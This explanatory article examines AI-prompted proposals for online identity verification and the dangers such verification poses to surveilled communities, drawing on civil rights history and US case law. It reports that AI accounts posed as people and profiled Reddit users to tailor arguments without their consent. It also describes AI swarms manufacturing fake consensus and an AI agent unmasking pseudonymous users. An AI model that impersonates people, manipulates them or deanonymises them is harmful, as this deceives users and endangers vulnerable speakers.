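# Online identity verification and communities with histories of state surveillance

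## Why AI has revived proposals to verify people online

Online identity verification means checking that the user of an account is a particular legal person, usually using a document, a face or a government record. Banks and tax offices do this routinely, but most of the web does not, and on many sites an email address and an invented name are enough to open an account. AI systems can now write, speak and browse well enough that other users mistake them for people. In response, governments, companies and researchers have revived the idea that people should prove something about themselves before they post, read or sign up. Some proposals would require a legal name, some an age, and some only evidence that the user is human.

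For many people, online verification would take a minute and mean giving up a little privacy. It could do much more harm to groups whose members a state has watched because of what they believe or whom they meet. In the United States, those groups include civil rights organisations, Black churches and mosques.

### The checks that stopped working

Websites have mostly checked for people indirectly, by looking for things that a person usually has and a program usually lacks. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) recounts that for years sites counted each network address as one user and, where that was too crude, added a puzzle (a CAPTCHA), such as clicking every traffic light in a grid of photographs. By 2010, people were already solving these puzzles for as little as a dollar per thousand.

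The puzzles now stop almost nobody who is willing to pay. Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Gates*, tested seven commercial solving services against four widely used defences. The services solved the puzzles every time, but their average success rate was only 23% against reCaptcha v3, a Google check that sets no puzzle and scores each visit on the visitor's behaviour and browser. Scoring therefore still stops much cheap automation, but it judges visitors by how ordinary they look, which is hard on people who have reason to hide. Porcelli notes that sites most often challenge users who share a network address, above all users of Tor, a network that conceals where a connection comes from.

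Phone numbers have a different weakness. A number costs an attacker about what it costs an honest user, and an attacker who expects a profit can buy many. Selfies are in trouble too. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, a paper by 32 authors from OpenAI, Microsoft, MIT and elsewhere, urge standards bodies to reconsider how far they trust selfie checks, because AI can fake the face. Human reviewers may not help much. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, a review of 30 experiments, includes one in which 166 American adults did worse than chance at picking out AI-made faces. (They were looking at pictures unaided. Software that compares a selfie with a passport photograph may do better.)

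### How much of the online public is fake

News coverage tends to measure the problem by the share of web traffic that is automated, which is a poor guide to it. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) puts that share at more than 53% in 2025, up from 51% a year earlier. Imperva sells defences against bots, and its parent company, Thales (2026), classes 13 of those 53 percentage points as harmless. In June 2026 the network company Cloudflare counted 57.5% of requests for web pages as automated, according to Tyson's *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments* (2026). Across all types of request, Cloudflare's data show a share of 35.5% for July to September 2026, up from 30.1% a year earlier, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026).

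The automated share is rising by either measure, but most of these programs are not impersonating anyone. According to PPC Land's breakdown, about half of the automated page requests in June came from crawlers that collect training data for AI, and another tenth came from search engines. An IBM engineer quoted in IBM's *The web's top user?* says that one question from a person to an AI research assistant can set off about 20 searches.

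Ramos reviewed 30 studies of whether people can recognise AI. In 17 of them, the researchers doubted that people do better than chance; in six, they concluded that people do. One of the 17 asked 565 participants to judge whether social media accounts belonged to bots or humans, and they did about as well as they would have by guessing. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers recognised 67% of the human-written posts but only 43% of those that AI had altered. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at once. When instructed to act like a person, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was judged to be the human 73% of the time, and models have improved a great deal since.

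Practice seems to help people recognise AI, and a warning may too, but a platform cannot count on its users having had either. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises research showing that people who use language models daily for their own writing spot AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. Ramos's review includes an experiment with only 21 participants, in which those who knew that their partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, against 52% for the rest.

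Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment on people who had not agreed to take part. They used 34 AI accounts to post more than 1,500 comments on a Reddit debating forum. The AI system adopted invented identities and inferred users' gender, age, ethnicity and politics from their old posts to tailor its arguments. The experiment was over by the time moderators and users objected, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026).

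A sockpuppet is a false account that poses as an independent person. A Sybil attack is the creation of many false identities to gain influence in a system. The Zurich experiment was small, but *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) describes what a large operation might look like. The "malicious AI swarm" it describes is a set of AI-run accounts that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a common aim in varied words, adapt to replies, work across platforms and need little human supervision. A single operator could run thousands of these accounts. People tend to adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think, so a group of accounts that look independent could manufacture a consensus that no single account could.

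Much of this is still a forecast. The components exist, but nobody has yet shown fully autonomous swarms in wide use, according to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026). The best-known campaign of the previous generation, run from Russia on Twitter in 2016, also did less than its reputation suggests. Only 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Such campaigns continue. In October 2026 the analysis firm Graphika found China-linked accounts posing as American voters on X, according to ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026). The same month, Drozdiak (2026) wrote in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* that foreign governments were using AI to plan propaganda, though it was unclear whether they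 had yet used those tactics to target the midterm elections. The evidence that AI can imitate a crowd is therefore much stronger than the evidence that imitation crowds have changed what people think or do.

### Anonymity, pseudonymity and unlinkability

Anonymous and pseudonymous people would lose different things to an identity check. Anonymity means acting without any name that others can connect to the person or to the person's other acts, as when someone leaves an unsigned leaflet on a doorstep. Pseudonymity means acting under a lasting name that is not one's legal name, such as "Publius" on the Federalist Papers or a Reddit username kept for ten years. Readers can come to trust a pseudonym, which they can't do with an unsigned leaflet, but every post under it adds to the evidence about its owner.

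AI has made that evidence much cheaper to use. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names and other direct identifiers, then gave a description of each user to an AI agent with web search. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%), and about nine in ten of the names it offered were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. These users had never tried to hide, and the researchers expect most pseudonymous accounts to be harder to identify. Still, this work once took a careful investigator hours, and that expense was most of what protected people from being identified. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group, put two effects of AI on the agenda of a September 2026 conference: it makes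 people easier to unmask, and it increases the demand that they verify themselves (Internet Society, *Future of Speech Online 2026*, 2026).

A credential is unlinkable if nobody can tell that two uses of it came from the same person. Suppose a woman uses one to prove that she is human to a mosque's discussion board and to a tenants' group. Even if the two sites pool their records, they can't learn from the credential that they had the same visitor. But the credential doesn't disguise what she writes there, and the Hacker News experiment shows how much a person's writing can give away.

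### Four things a person might have to prove

Sorted by how much they reveal, the proposals form a rough scale.

| What the user proves | What other users see | What the site learns | Problem it is meant to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real name, shown | The name | The name | Abuse and impersonation by people who risk no consequences |
| Legal identity, on file | A pseudonym, if the user prefers | The legal name, usually from a document | Influential or unlawful accounts that nobody can trace |
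| Age only | Nothing new | Whether the user is above an age limit | Children's access to restricted material |
| Humanity only | At most, that a person holds the account | That a person holds the account | Sockpuppets and Sybil attacks |

A real-name rule is a law or platform policy that ties an account to a legal or everyday name, which may be shown publicly or kept on file. Facebook is the best-known supporter of showing names publicly. The argument for doing so is that people behave better when their reputation is at stake, and it predates convincing chatbots by many years.

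Keeping a user's name on file is meant to preserve accountability without public exposure. *Governments Should Mandate Tiered Anonymity on Social-Media Platforms* (Khachaturov, Schnyder and Mullins, 2025) proposes leaving small accounts alone, requiring a private check of government ID once an account has enough reach, and adding fact-checking for the largest accounts. The paper distinguishes this from a blanket real-name policy. The threshold spares most users, but it might not spare people in communities with histories of state surveillance. In one version of the rule, a single post that crosses the threshold moves the whole account up a tier, so a protester whose video spread widely would have to hand over an ID at about the time officials became interested in them. Elsewhere the paper suggests averaging reach over about three months, which would soften this effect. Governments have also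 moved toward verification, with varying degrees of compulsion. Britain's Online Safety Act requires the largest platforms to offer verification to adults who want it, while Chinese authorities proposed a national system that ties online activity to legal identity.

Age checks have the widest political support because they are meant to protect children. Lawmakers in Britain and many US states have required them, and in April 2026 the European Commission urged member states to make an age-checking app available by the end of the year. In principle, a site only needs to know whether a user is old enough, but someone has to check, and anyone who does so by scanning a driving licence learns far more than the user's age.

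Adler and colleagues propose a personhood credential, a digital credential that shows its holder is human and reveals nothing else. Each issuer checks people and grants only one credential per person, which a site, called the verifier, can later accept. The design relies on a step that AI cannot perform, such as appearing at an office, and on cryptography that AI cannot forge. Several of its proponents work for companies that build the AI systems in question, but that is no reason to dismiss the idea. The proponents say they fear that institutions without a better option will adopt ID systems that link a person's legal name to a complete record of what the person does online. Porcelli has since proposed a version that would use the European Union's digital identity wallets.

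Even this mildest check can't stop a verified human from pasting in text that a machine wrote, and someone still has to enrol people. Tobin South, a co-author, concedes in MIT News' *3 Questions* that having to go somewhere in person could be frightening where the trip is difficult or dangerous.

### Why a list of names weighs more on some groups

A community with a history of state surveillance is a group whose members a government has watched because of their race, religion or politics, without evidence against each of them. A list of such a group's members is sensitive in itself. Unlike a hardware shop's customer list, which reveals little about the customers, a list of the people who post on a mosque's forum reveals what they probably believe and whom they know. An official who wants to put pressure on the group can use the list to target its members one by one, and so can an employer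 or a hostile neighbour if the list leaks.

Identity records can also outlast the purpose they were collected for and be used for another, which is called secondary use. A company that collects IDs to stop bots cannot promise that a later government won't demand them. People who know that their parents' church or organisation was under surveillance have good reason to discount any such promise.

Some people will give up lawful speech or association because they fear being watched or punished, even before anyone misuses their information. This is called a chilling effect. For example, a forum member might stop posting about a legal march once the forum starts asking for a driving licence, even if no official ever requests the file. In *Anonymity is Important for Democracy — and It’s Also at Risk*, Adams and Gabriele (2026) argue that the conditions for a chilling effect now exist in the United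 States. They cite a presidential memorandum of September 2025 on domestic terrorism, which lists "anti-capitalism" and "extremism on migration, race and gender" among its indicators, and argue that it could lead people to censor themselves even if nobody enforces it. Adams works for the Wikimedia Foundation, which has a stake in the argument because its volunteers often write under pseudonyms.

The same communities can also benefit from verification, which accounts of the danger sometimes omit. Schroeder and colleagues warn that swarms could infiltrate vulnerable communities with tailored appeals, or bury dissidents and journalists in abuse that looks spontaneous. A civil rights group is also harmed when invented members fill its forum. Schroeder and colleagues favour stronger checks that users are real people, while allowing verified users to post anonymously, but they warn that real-identity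 rules endanger activists and whistleblowers.

How that trade turns out is partly a matter of record, because states and companies have been collecting names for a long time. Five questions make it possible to compare a paper membership roll with an iris scan:

1. What record is there? A yes-or-no answer about age leaves less behind than a copy of a passport.
2. Who holds it? A ministry, a platform, a contractor and the group itself have different reasons to guard it.
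3. Who can obtain it, and how? The route may be a court order, a purchase or a theft. It may also be an administrative subpoena, a demand for records that a US agency issues itself, without a judge's approval.
4. What happened to speech or membership? Counts from before and after are the best evidence, and they are often missing, since people who leave quietly seldom say why.
5. What security did anyone gain? A prediction that a rule will deter bots does not answer this. A fall in abusive comments or fake accounts after the rule took effect might.

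## Alabama's demand for the NAACP's membership list

The main American precedent on membership lists began as a dispute about business registration. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) was a New York corporation that had worked through local branches in Alabama since 1918. Alabama required out-of-state corporations to register before doing business there, by filing their charters and naming a local office and an agent who could accept legal papers. The U.S. Supreme Court later noted that registration cost $10 and that a corporation that failed to register owed the state $1,000 for each offence. The NAACP had never registered because it considered itself exempt. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, Alabama began enforcing the requirement against the NAACP in 1956 in response to *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the ruling against segregated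 schools.

On 1 June 1956 the state's attorney general, John Patterson, sued to expel the NAACP from Alabama. His complaint cited the group's failure to register with the state and its support for the Montgomery bus boycott and for Autherine Lucy, a Black student trying to enrol at the University of Alabama. The same day, without hearing the NAACP, Judge Walter B. Jones banned it from operating in the state, recruiting members or collecting dues. He also forbade it to register, so it could no longer correct the failure cited in the complaint. The state had not requested the ban on registering, according to the NAACP's petition for the Supreme Court's 1956 term.

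In July Patterson said that he needed the NAACP's records to prepare for trial. The U.S. Supreme Court's *NAACP v. Alabama Transcript of Record* (1957) reproduces Jones's order, which covered the name, address and dues of every member in Alabama but left out the list of donors that Patterson had also wanted. The NAACP offered to file the registration forms, and it eventually handed over nearly everything except the names of its ordinary members. Patterson testified that he would not need the records if the NAACP admitted to doing business in Alabama. Jones held the NAACP in contempt on 25 July and fined it $10,000. Six days later he raised the fine to $100,000, more than three times the $27,309 that the NAACP had raised in Alabama in the year before the ban.

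The contempt ruling also kept the ban in place. Under Alabama law, a party in contempt could not get a hearing on the rest of its case, so no court would consider whether the temporary ban was lawful. In July 1956 Alabama's Supreme Court told the NAACP which kind of petition to file, but in December it ruled that this was the wrong kind.

The US Supreme Court threw out the fine in June 1958. Alabama's Supreme Court then upheld it again, saying the justices in Washington had been "mistaken" about how far the NAACP had otherwise complied, as FIRE's *National Association for the Advancement of Colored People v. Alabama* recounts. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision too, in 1959. Two years later it set a deadline for a trial, and four days before the deadline a state court made the ban permanent. Alabama's Supreme Court upheld the ban without considering the constitutional claims, because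 it objected to how the NAACP's brief grouped its arguments. The US Supreme Court found that this objection rested entirely on the brief's numbered subdivisions. On 1 June 1964, it ordered Alabama to lift the ban, eight years to the day after Jones had imposed it.

### Why the Court protected the names

Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote the 1958 opinion for a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court. Alabama had argued that a corporation could not claim rights that belonged to its members. Harlan replied that members who had to claim the right themselves would lose it by identifying themselves. He held that forced disclosure can restrain association as effectively as a direct prohibition, because members who expect exposure may leave and other people may never join.

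The evidence of reprisals was strong, though some of it was indirect. The NAACP submitted sworn statements from members in Selma who had lost their jobs after their names were published, but the names came from a petition for school desegregation, not a membership list. Local laws also allowed school boards in two counties to dismiss teachers who belonged to groups that favoured integration. In its petition to the Supreme Court, the NAACP quoted a spokesman for the White Citizens' Council, a segregationist network, who promised to make it hard for any Black supporter of desegregation to "find and hold a job, get credit or renew a mortgage". Alabama did not dispute the NAACP's evidence that exposure had led to reprisals.

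Alabama's Attorney General conceded in *NAACP v. Alabama Brief and Argument for Respondent* (1957) that members might face economic and social pressure, but argued that the state was not responsible because the pressure would come from private individuals, whom the Constitution does not restrain. Harlan rejected this because the private pressure would take hold only after the state had used its power to expose the members. This step in his reasoning matters most for identity records, since a government can do great harm with a list without punishing anyone on it. Private and official pressure were also hard to separate in Alabama, where, according to the NAACP's petition, Montgomery's city commissioners belonged to the White Citizens' Council.

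Harlan last considered what Alabama would gain from the list. The state wanted the names only to find out whether the NAACP was doing business in Alabama, and the NAACP had already admitted its activities there, so the list would have added almost nothing relevant. However, the decision is narrower than its reputation suggests. The NAACP had not objected to naming its officers and employees, and Harlan suggested that Alabama was entitled to that information.

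### What happened to membership

Southern membership of the NAACP fell from almost 130,000 in 1955 to under 80,000 in 1957, according to the Civil Rights Movement Archive's *Civil Rights Movement History 1956*. The NAACP lost 246 branches in the South between 1955 and 1958. In Louisiana, membership dropped from 13,000 in 65 branches to 1,700 in seven.

It is hard to say how much of this was caused by disclosure. Alabama, the most famous case, doesn't show the effect of disclosure, because the state never obtained the list and the ban stopped the work of all 58 branches anyway. Louisiana provides better evidence. In 1956 it began to enforce a 1924 law requiring organisations to file their membership lists every year. A few NAACP branches complied, and the White Citizens' Councils promptly organised economic reprisals against their members. But Louisiana also obtained a court order against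 the NAACP and made support for school integration a ground for dismissing teachers, so the effect of disclosure is hard to isolate there too.

Teachers were a mainstay of the NAACP, and several states targeted their jobs. Cunningham's *Hell Is Popping Here in South Carolina* (2021) describes how teachers lost their jobs over South Carolina's anti-NAACP oath, including 21 at a single school. Septima Clark, a teacher in Charleston, signed letters asking 726 Black colleagues to oppose the state's restrictions, and only 26 replied. The Mississippi office of the NAACP (1958) told members that the state's membership had fallen to the lowest in the country. But Mississippi is not among the six states where, according to the archive, courts ordered the NAACP to surrender its membership lists. The Encyclopedia of Alabama's *National Association for the Advancement of Colored People in Alabama* also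 lists internal problems, including ineffective leadership and factionalism, among the threats to the Alabama branches.

This evidence is unlikely to yield a figure for the effect of disclosure alone, and disclosure was not really separate from the other pressures. A rule against employing NAACP members would frighten a teacher only if the school board could find out who the members were, so Mississippi required teachers to list every organisation they had belonged to in the previous five years.

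Activism also fell less than membership did. In Birmingham, the minister Fred Shuttlesworth responded to the ban by founding a new group, the Alabama Christian Movement for Human Rights, and activists elsewhere formed similar groups.

### The Ku Klux Klan's list

Alabama had a Supreme Court precedent in its favour, *Bryant v. Zimmerman* (1928), which had upheld a New York law requiring certain oath-bound associations to file a roster of their members. The state had prosecuted Bryant for remaining a member of the Ku Klux Klan in Buffalo, which had not filed one. The Court accepted that disclosure would deter people and counted this in the requirement's favour, since members whose names were on file would be less tempted to break the law.

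Harlan distinguished the earlier decision because it rested on the Klan's record of violence and unlawful intimidation, which New York's legislators knew about when they passed the law. The Klan had also refused to tell New York anything, whereas the NAACP had supplied everything but the names of ordinary members.

This is persuasive on the facts but less comfortable as a general rule, because somebody has to decide which groups are dangerous, and Southern officials were describing the NAACP as a communist tool. For example, legislators wrote Louisiana's 1924 law to target the Klan, but according to the Civil Rights Movement Archive, nobody enforced it against any group until the state used it against the NAACP 32 years later.

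Alabama also made an argument in its brief that would fit a debate about sockpuppets. It contended that in an age of "subliminal advertising" the public had a right to know who was trying to shape its opinions, and that organisations that hid their membership could end up destroying the right to dissent. It complained that the NAACP's theory would give the least popular groups the most freedom from scrutiny. Both points have some merit, but Alabama already knew that the NAACP was behind the NAACP's campaigns, and the names of a few thousand ordinary members would have added little to the public's understanding of them.

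### From membership lists to anonymous speech

The Court soon applied the same reasoning to other demands. In *Bates v. Little Rock* (1960), two Arkansas cities wanted the names of NAACP members under ordinances that taxed occupations. The justices saw no connection between the tax and the names. They also had more direct evidence of a chilling effect than in the Alabama case, including testimony that fear of exposure had led people to leave the NAACP or not to join.

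*Gibson v. Florida Legislative Investigation Committee* (1963) involved a narrower request than Alabama's. A committee looking for communists in the NAACP's Miami branch wanted its president, Theodore Gibson, to bring the membership list and consult it while testifying about particular people, but did not ask him to hand it over. The Court ruled for Gibson by five votes to four, holding that a state must show a substantial relation between the names it seeks and a compelling interest. Justice Harlan, who had written the Court's opinion in *NAACP v. Alabama*, dissented.

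*Talley v. California* (1960) extended protection from membership lists to anonymous leaflets. Los Angeles prohibited handbills that did not name the people responsible for them, and Talley had distributed leaflets calling for a boycott over discrimination in hiring. The Court struck down the ordinance, observing that persecuted groups have often had to criticise their oppressors anonymously or not at all.

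Margaret McIntyre, the speaker in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), did not belong to a persecuted group. Ohio fined her $100 for unsigned leaflets opposing a school tax. The Court held that authors may withhold their names for any reason, including a wish for privacy. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in dissent that anonymity encourages wrongdoing by removing accountability, which is still the main argument for real-name rules.

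*Watchtower Bible & Tract Society v. Village of Stratton* (2002) is the closest of these cases to an identity check before posting. An Ohio village required people to register by name with the mayor's office before promoting a cause door to door, and Jehovah's Witnesses sued. The Court held that registration took away canvassers' anonymity even though householders could see their faces, and that people should not have to notify the government before talking to their neighbours. The village said it was trying to prevent fraud and crime, but the Court doubted that registration would help much, partly because criminals could give false names that nobody checked. A system that did check names might therefore be easier to justify on security grounds than Stratton's, but also do more harm to anonymity.

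Elections are the biggest exception. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Court upheld laws requiring public disclosure of campaign donors' names, but said small parties could win an exemption by showing a reasonable probability of reprisals.

In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court struck down, by six votes to three, a California rule that required charities to report their largest donors to the attorney general. The state had promised to keep the names confidential, but its staff had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the forms online. The state said it needed the information to detect fraud, but its investigators had hardly used it. The Court held that California should have considered less intrusive methods, such as asking for names only when investigating a particular charity. The ruling covered every charity, including those whose donors had nothing to fear.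 Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the Court had abandoned its old requirement that a group show a real risk of reprisals.

In April 2026 the Court considered a targeted demand of that kind. New Jersey's attorney general had ordered First Choice, a chain of anti-abortion pregnancy centres, to disclose its donors' names, addresses and workplaces (The Washington Times, 2026). The state wanted to ask a sample of the donors whether the centres had misled them about providing abortions (Citizen Tribune, *Supreme Court bolsters donors’ free speech rights*). All nine justices held that First Choice could challenge the demand in federal court. The injury arose when the state issued the subpoena, before any court had enforced it (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, *First Choice Women’s Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, 2026). Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to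 Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026) quotes the holding that such demands chill association even when only officials would see the names.

Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Anti-Abortion Centers in Subpoena Fight* (2026) went further than the decision did, reporting that New Jersey had probably violated the First Amendment. Americans United for Life welcomed the result, but its *First Choice Decision Analysis* (2026) describes the ruling as a narrow one about who may sue. The U.S. Supreme Court's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) sent the case back to the appeals court without deciding whether New Jersey could have the names. Still, the principle from the Alabama case now has support across political lines. The American Civil Liberties Union, which supports abortion rights, backed First Choice's constitutional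 claim, according to WHYY's *Supreme Court sides with N.J. anti-abortion center*.

### Where the protection stops

These rulings restrain governments, so they do not stop a private platform from asking for a passport, and a user who objects can usually only go elsewhere. The First Amendment does apply when a law requires the platform to ask, but challenges under it do not always succeed. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court allowed Texas to require age checks on pornographic sites.

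A platform's records are also less well defended than the NAACP's were. The NAACP kept its own list, had excellent lawyers, and was willing to risk a ruinous fine to protect its members. A company that holds the names of a mosque forum's users may have no such commitment to them, and complying with a demand usually costs less than fighting it. US agencies have recently demanded that technology companies identify people who criticise immigration enforcement.

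Users have some protection in private lawsuits, because a court order to unmask somebody is itself an act of government. In *Dendrite International v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court held that a company suing anonymous critics must try to notify them before it can learn their names, so that they can contest the demand. The company must also identify the statements it is suing over and produce evidence for its claim. The judge must then weigh the strength of the case against the right to speak anonymously. Many other American courts have adopted some version of this test.

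## Surveillance of Black churches and civil rights groups

Alabama had to ask the NAACP for its membership list, so the NAACP could challenge the demand in court. The FBI, state agencies and city police mostly compiled their own lists in secret, which left the people on them with no such demand to challenge. The fullest account of the federal lists comes from a Senate committee led by Frank Church, which investigated US intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976.

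The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) counted more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files at FBI headquarters, including 65,000 opened in 1972. The Army had kept files on an estimated 100,000 Americans between the mid-1960s and 1971. The committee questioned about 800 witnesses and obtained some 110,000 pages of documents, but it cautioned that it had looked mainly at problem areas. Its examples are therefore better evidence of what the agencies were capable of than of how most intelligence officers spent their time.

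### How officials learned who belonged

The government relied mainly on secret informants. One report on the women's liberation movement named every woman who attended the meetings. Army agents infiltrated a coalition of church youth groups in Colorado and went to a priests' conference on birth control in Washington. In 1970 the FBI ordered investigations of every Black student union, including those with no link to disorder. A former head of FBI intelligence said the files could be useful if the students ever applied for government jobs.

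Officials could make little use of a name in an informant's report unless they could find it again. FBI files typically covered several people or groups, and agents could look up each of them in the General Name Index. Someone who had only gone to a meeting could therefore turn up in a search years later. The CIA built a computer index of nearly 1.5 million names from about 250,000 letters it had opened and photographed.

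Police and state investigators in the South also wrote down the licence numbers of cars parked outside civil rights meetings, many of which took place in churches. The state's vehicle register linked each number to the owner's name and address. A website that keeps users' legal names similarly links each pseudonym to a person.

In Memphis, police intelligence officers tracked bank, telephone and student records and monitored mail without a warrant, according to the ACLU of Tennessee's *BLACKLISTED* (2017). This is a plaintiff's account, since the ACLU, a civil liberties group, sued the city over the surveillance. It is still a plausible example of secondary use, because banks and universities had collected those records for ordinary business.

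### The FBI's campaign against Martin Luther King

In 1962 the FBI opened a security investigation of the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), the church-based organisation that King led. It suspected that King was taking advice from two Communists, according to the National Archives' *JFK Assassination Records*. The FBI also gave Communist influence as its reason for bugging King and tapping his phones, according to The New York Review of Books. At least four times, agents obtained information about King and the SCLC by entering premises illegally.

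People and groups the FBI suspected of Communist ties found it almost impossible to clear themselves. When an FBI field office concluded that one of King's advisers was not a Communist sympathiser, headquarters told it to keep investigating him because there was no substantial evidence that he was anti-Communist either. The Church Committee found that the FBI had investigated the NAACP for more than 25 years, although a report from the first year had said that the group tended to "steer clear of Communist activities".

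From 1956 to 1971 the FBI also ran COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", a set of more than 2,000 secret operations to disrupt political groups and discredit their members. The targets included the Communist Party, the Ku Klux Klan and organisations that the FBI labelled "black nationalist", among them the nonviolent and racially integrated SCLC. The Church Committee described anonymous attempts to break up marriages, drive people out of their professions and provoke rivalries that might end in deaths. For these attempts, agents needed to know a target's name, employer and spouse, and whom the target distrusted.

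In November 1964 the FBI sent King a tape made with microphones hidden in his hotel rooms, along with an unsigned letter written as if by a disappointed Black American. King took the letter as an invitation to kill himself.

The FBI said it was protecting national security and preventing violence. The Church Committee accepted that intelligence work had sometimes prevented bombings and foreign spying, but it concluded that the agencies had investigated many people who were not suspected of a crime, and had regularly collected political and personal information that served no legitimate purpose. Programmes that began with a narrow aim had spread. A witness who had coordinated a 1970 plan for more domestic spying described the risk of moving from "the kid with a bomb" to the kid with a picket sign, and then to the kid with the wrong bumper sticker.

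This surveillance probably harmed security too. The Church Committee noted that the FBI had emphasised domestic dissent more than organised crime. Some people told the committee that monitoring protesters had weakened the FBI's work against foreign spies.

### What Mississippi did with its files

Mississippi's legislature created the State Sovereignty Commission in March 1956 to resist federal "encroachment", which in practice meant desegregation. The commission had only a handful of investigators, so it depended on informants, some paid $500 a month, according to the Mississippi Department of Archives and History's *Sovereignty Commission Online*. Local police also gave it letters and leaflets they had seized in raids. The commission sorted this material by place and person and shared information with other states, according to the Mississippi Department of Archives and History (2021). It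 eventually had files on more than 10,000 people and used the files to smear civil rights workers and get them fired, as Our Tupelo's *on this day in 1998* recounts.

Clyde Kennard, a Black army veteran and poultry farmer, repeatedly tried to enrol at the all-white Mississippi Southern College in the late 1950s. A commission investigator compiled a report on his background and finances. In 1959 police arrested him on a liquor charge straight after he met the college's president, and in 1960 a court sentenced him to seven years in prison for arranging the theft of $25 worth of chicken feed. He died of cancer in 1963, a few months after his release. A Mississippi judge threw out the conviction in 2006, after the main witness against him had recanted. The file helped officials look for ways to stop Kennard, but it was not the only cause of what happened to him, since his applications were public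 knowledge.

The commission's information also reached people willing to kill. In 1964 it circulated the licence number of a station wagon belonging to civil rights workers in Meridian. That June, Klansmen murdered three of the workers, James Chaney, Andrew Goodman and Michael Schwerner, after a deputy sheriff stopped them in that car. It is unclear whether the killers relied on this information, because local officers may already have known the car.

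Other reprisals relied on public information. A 1962 Mississippi law required local newspapers to print the names of people who applied to register to vote, which allowed landlords to identify and evict tenants who had applied.

The commission's actions are often hard to separate from private retaliation. Between 1960 and 1964 it gave $193,500 to the segregationist Citizens' Councils. In 1962 it targeted Hazel Brannon Smith, a white newspaper editor who had befriended civil rights workers and was already struggling against a Citizens' Council boycott, according to Southern Changes' *Grand Opening*.

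Officials described all this as a way of keeping the peace. Governor J.P. Coleman said he used the commission to reduce racial conflict and violence, and Erle Johnston, a later director of the commission, called its investigations "preventative medicine". But Johnston told staff to remove "incriminating" reports, especially those showing that the commission had helped county officials stop Black people from registering to vote. The surviving papers therefore probably understate what the commission did.

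The commission closed in 1973, and legislators considered destroying its records but instead sealed them until 2027. The ACLU sued to open them, and the case took 21 years, largely because the people under surveillance had a privacy interest in what the files said about them. A judge opened most of the records in 1998, and since 2002 anyone has been able to read them online. The files are now valuable evidence against the commission, but they also contain decades-old gossip about its targets.

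### Why such harm is hard to bring to court

The Church Committee found that most disputes over domestic intelligence never reached a court, and that judges were reluctant to deal with those that did. Secrecy was one reason disputes stayed out of court. A woman who lost her job after an anonymous letter to her employer might never suspect that the FBI had written it.

Activists who knew about the Army's files sued in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), arguing that the surveillance discouraged them and others from speaking. The US Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a "subjective" chill was not enough, and that plaintiffs must show a specific present harm or a threat of specific future harm. He distinguished the case from earlier ones in which the government had ordered, prohibited or demanded something, because the Army had only watched.

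Burger's rule has a reasonable purpose, since without it anyone who disliked an intelligence programme could ask a judge to supervise it. But it leaves people with little recourse against a chilling effect, because those who keep attending meetings seem unharmed and those who stay away can point only to their own fear.

In the 1980s, churches in the Sanctuary movement sheltered people fleeing Central America, many of them from El Salvador, whom the US government regarded as illegal immigrants. In 1984 the Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) began an undercover investigation of the movement in Arizona. Two informants recorded about 100 hours of conversation with hidden devices, according to Christianity Today's *The Sanctuary Decision*. The investigation led to eight people being convicted of smuggling, but prosecutors did not use the tapes at the trial. Supporters said the movement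 had already described its activities in press releases.

The INS said that its agents had gone to meetings about smuggling, not to worship, but the two were hard to separate. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Churches Sue U.S. Over INS Infiltration* reports that one informant testified that he had attended Sunday-night Bible study at a Lutheran church in Phoenix, and that people there had discussed plans to bring Central Americans into the country.

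Four congregations and two national denominations sued in *Presbyterian Church v. United States*, saying that members had withdrawn from church life, a Bible study group had folded for lack of participants, financial and other support had fallen, and congregants had become less willing to seek pastoral counselling. A trial judge dismissed the case, but a federal appeals court reversed that decision 3–0 in 1989, as the Los Angeles Times' *Suits Against U.S. for Spying on Churches OKd by Court* reported. The appeals court held that the churches, unlike the plaintiffs in *Laird*, had described a concrete injury to their religious mission. However, according to Church Law & Tax, it rejected their claim of an unreasonable search because the privacy protection they relied on did not extend to services open to the public.

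At that stage the court had to assume the churches' claims were true, so the ruling is not evidence of how many people left. In December 1990 the trial court ruled partly in the churches' favor, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Sanctuary Churches Win Partial Victory*. It held that the government needed a good-faith purpose for investigating religious activity, and that its agents must not go beyond the invitation a church had given them.

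This approach works best for established organisations, such as a church that can compare its attendance and donations before and after an investigation. An online prayer group with pseudonymous members and no budget would find such a comparison much harder to make.

### Memphis and the "Bob Smith" account

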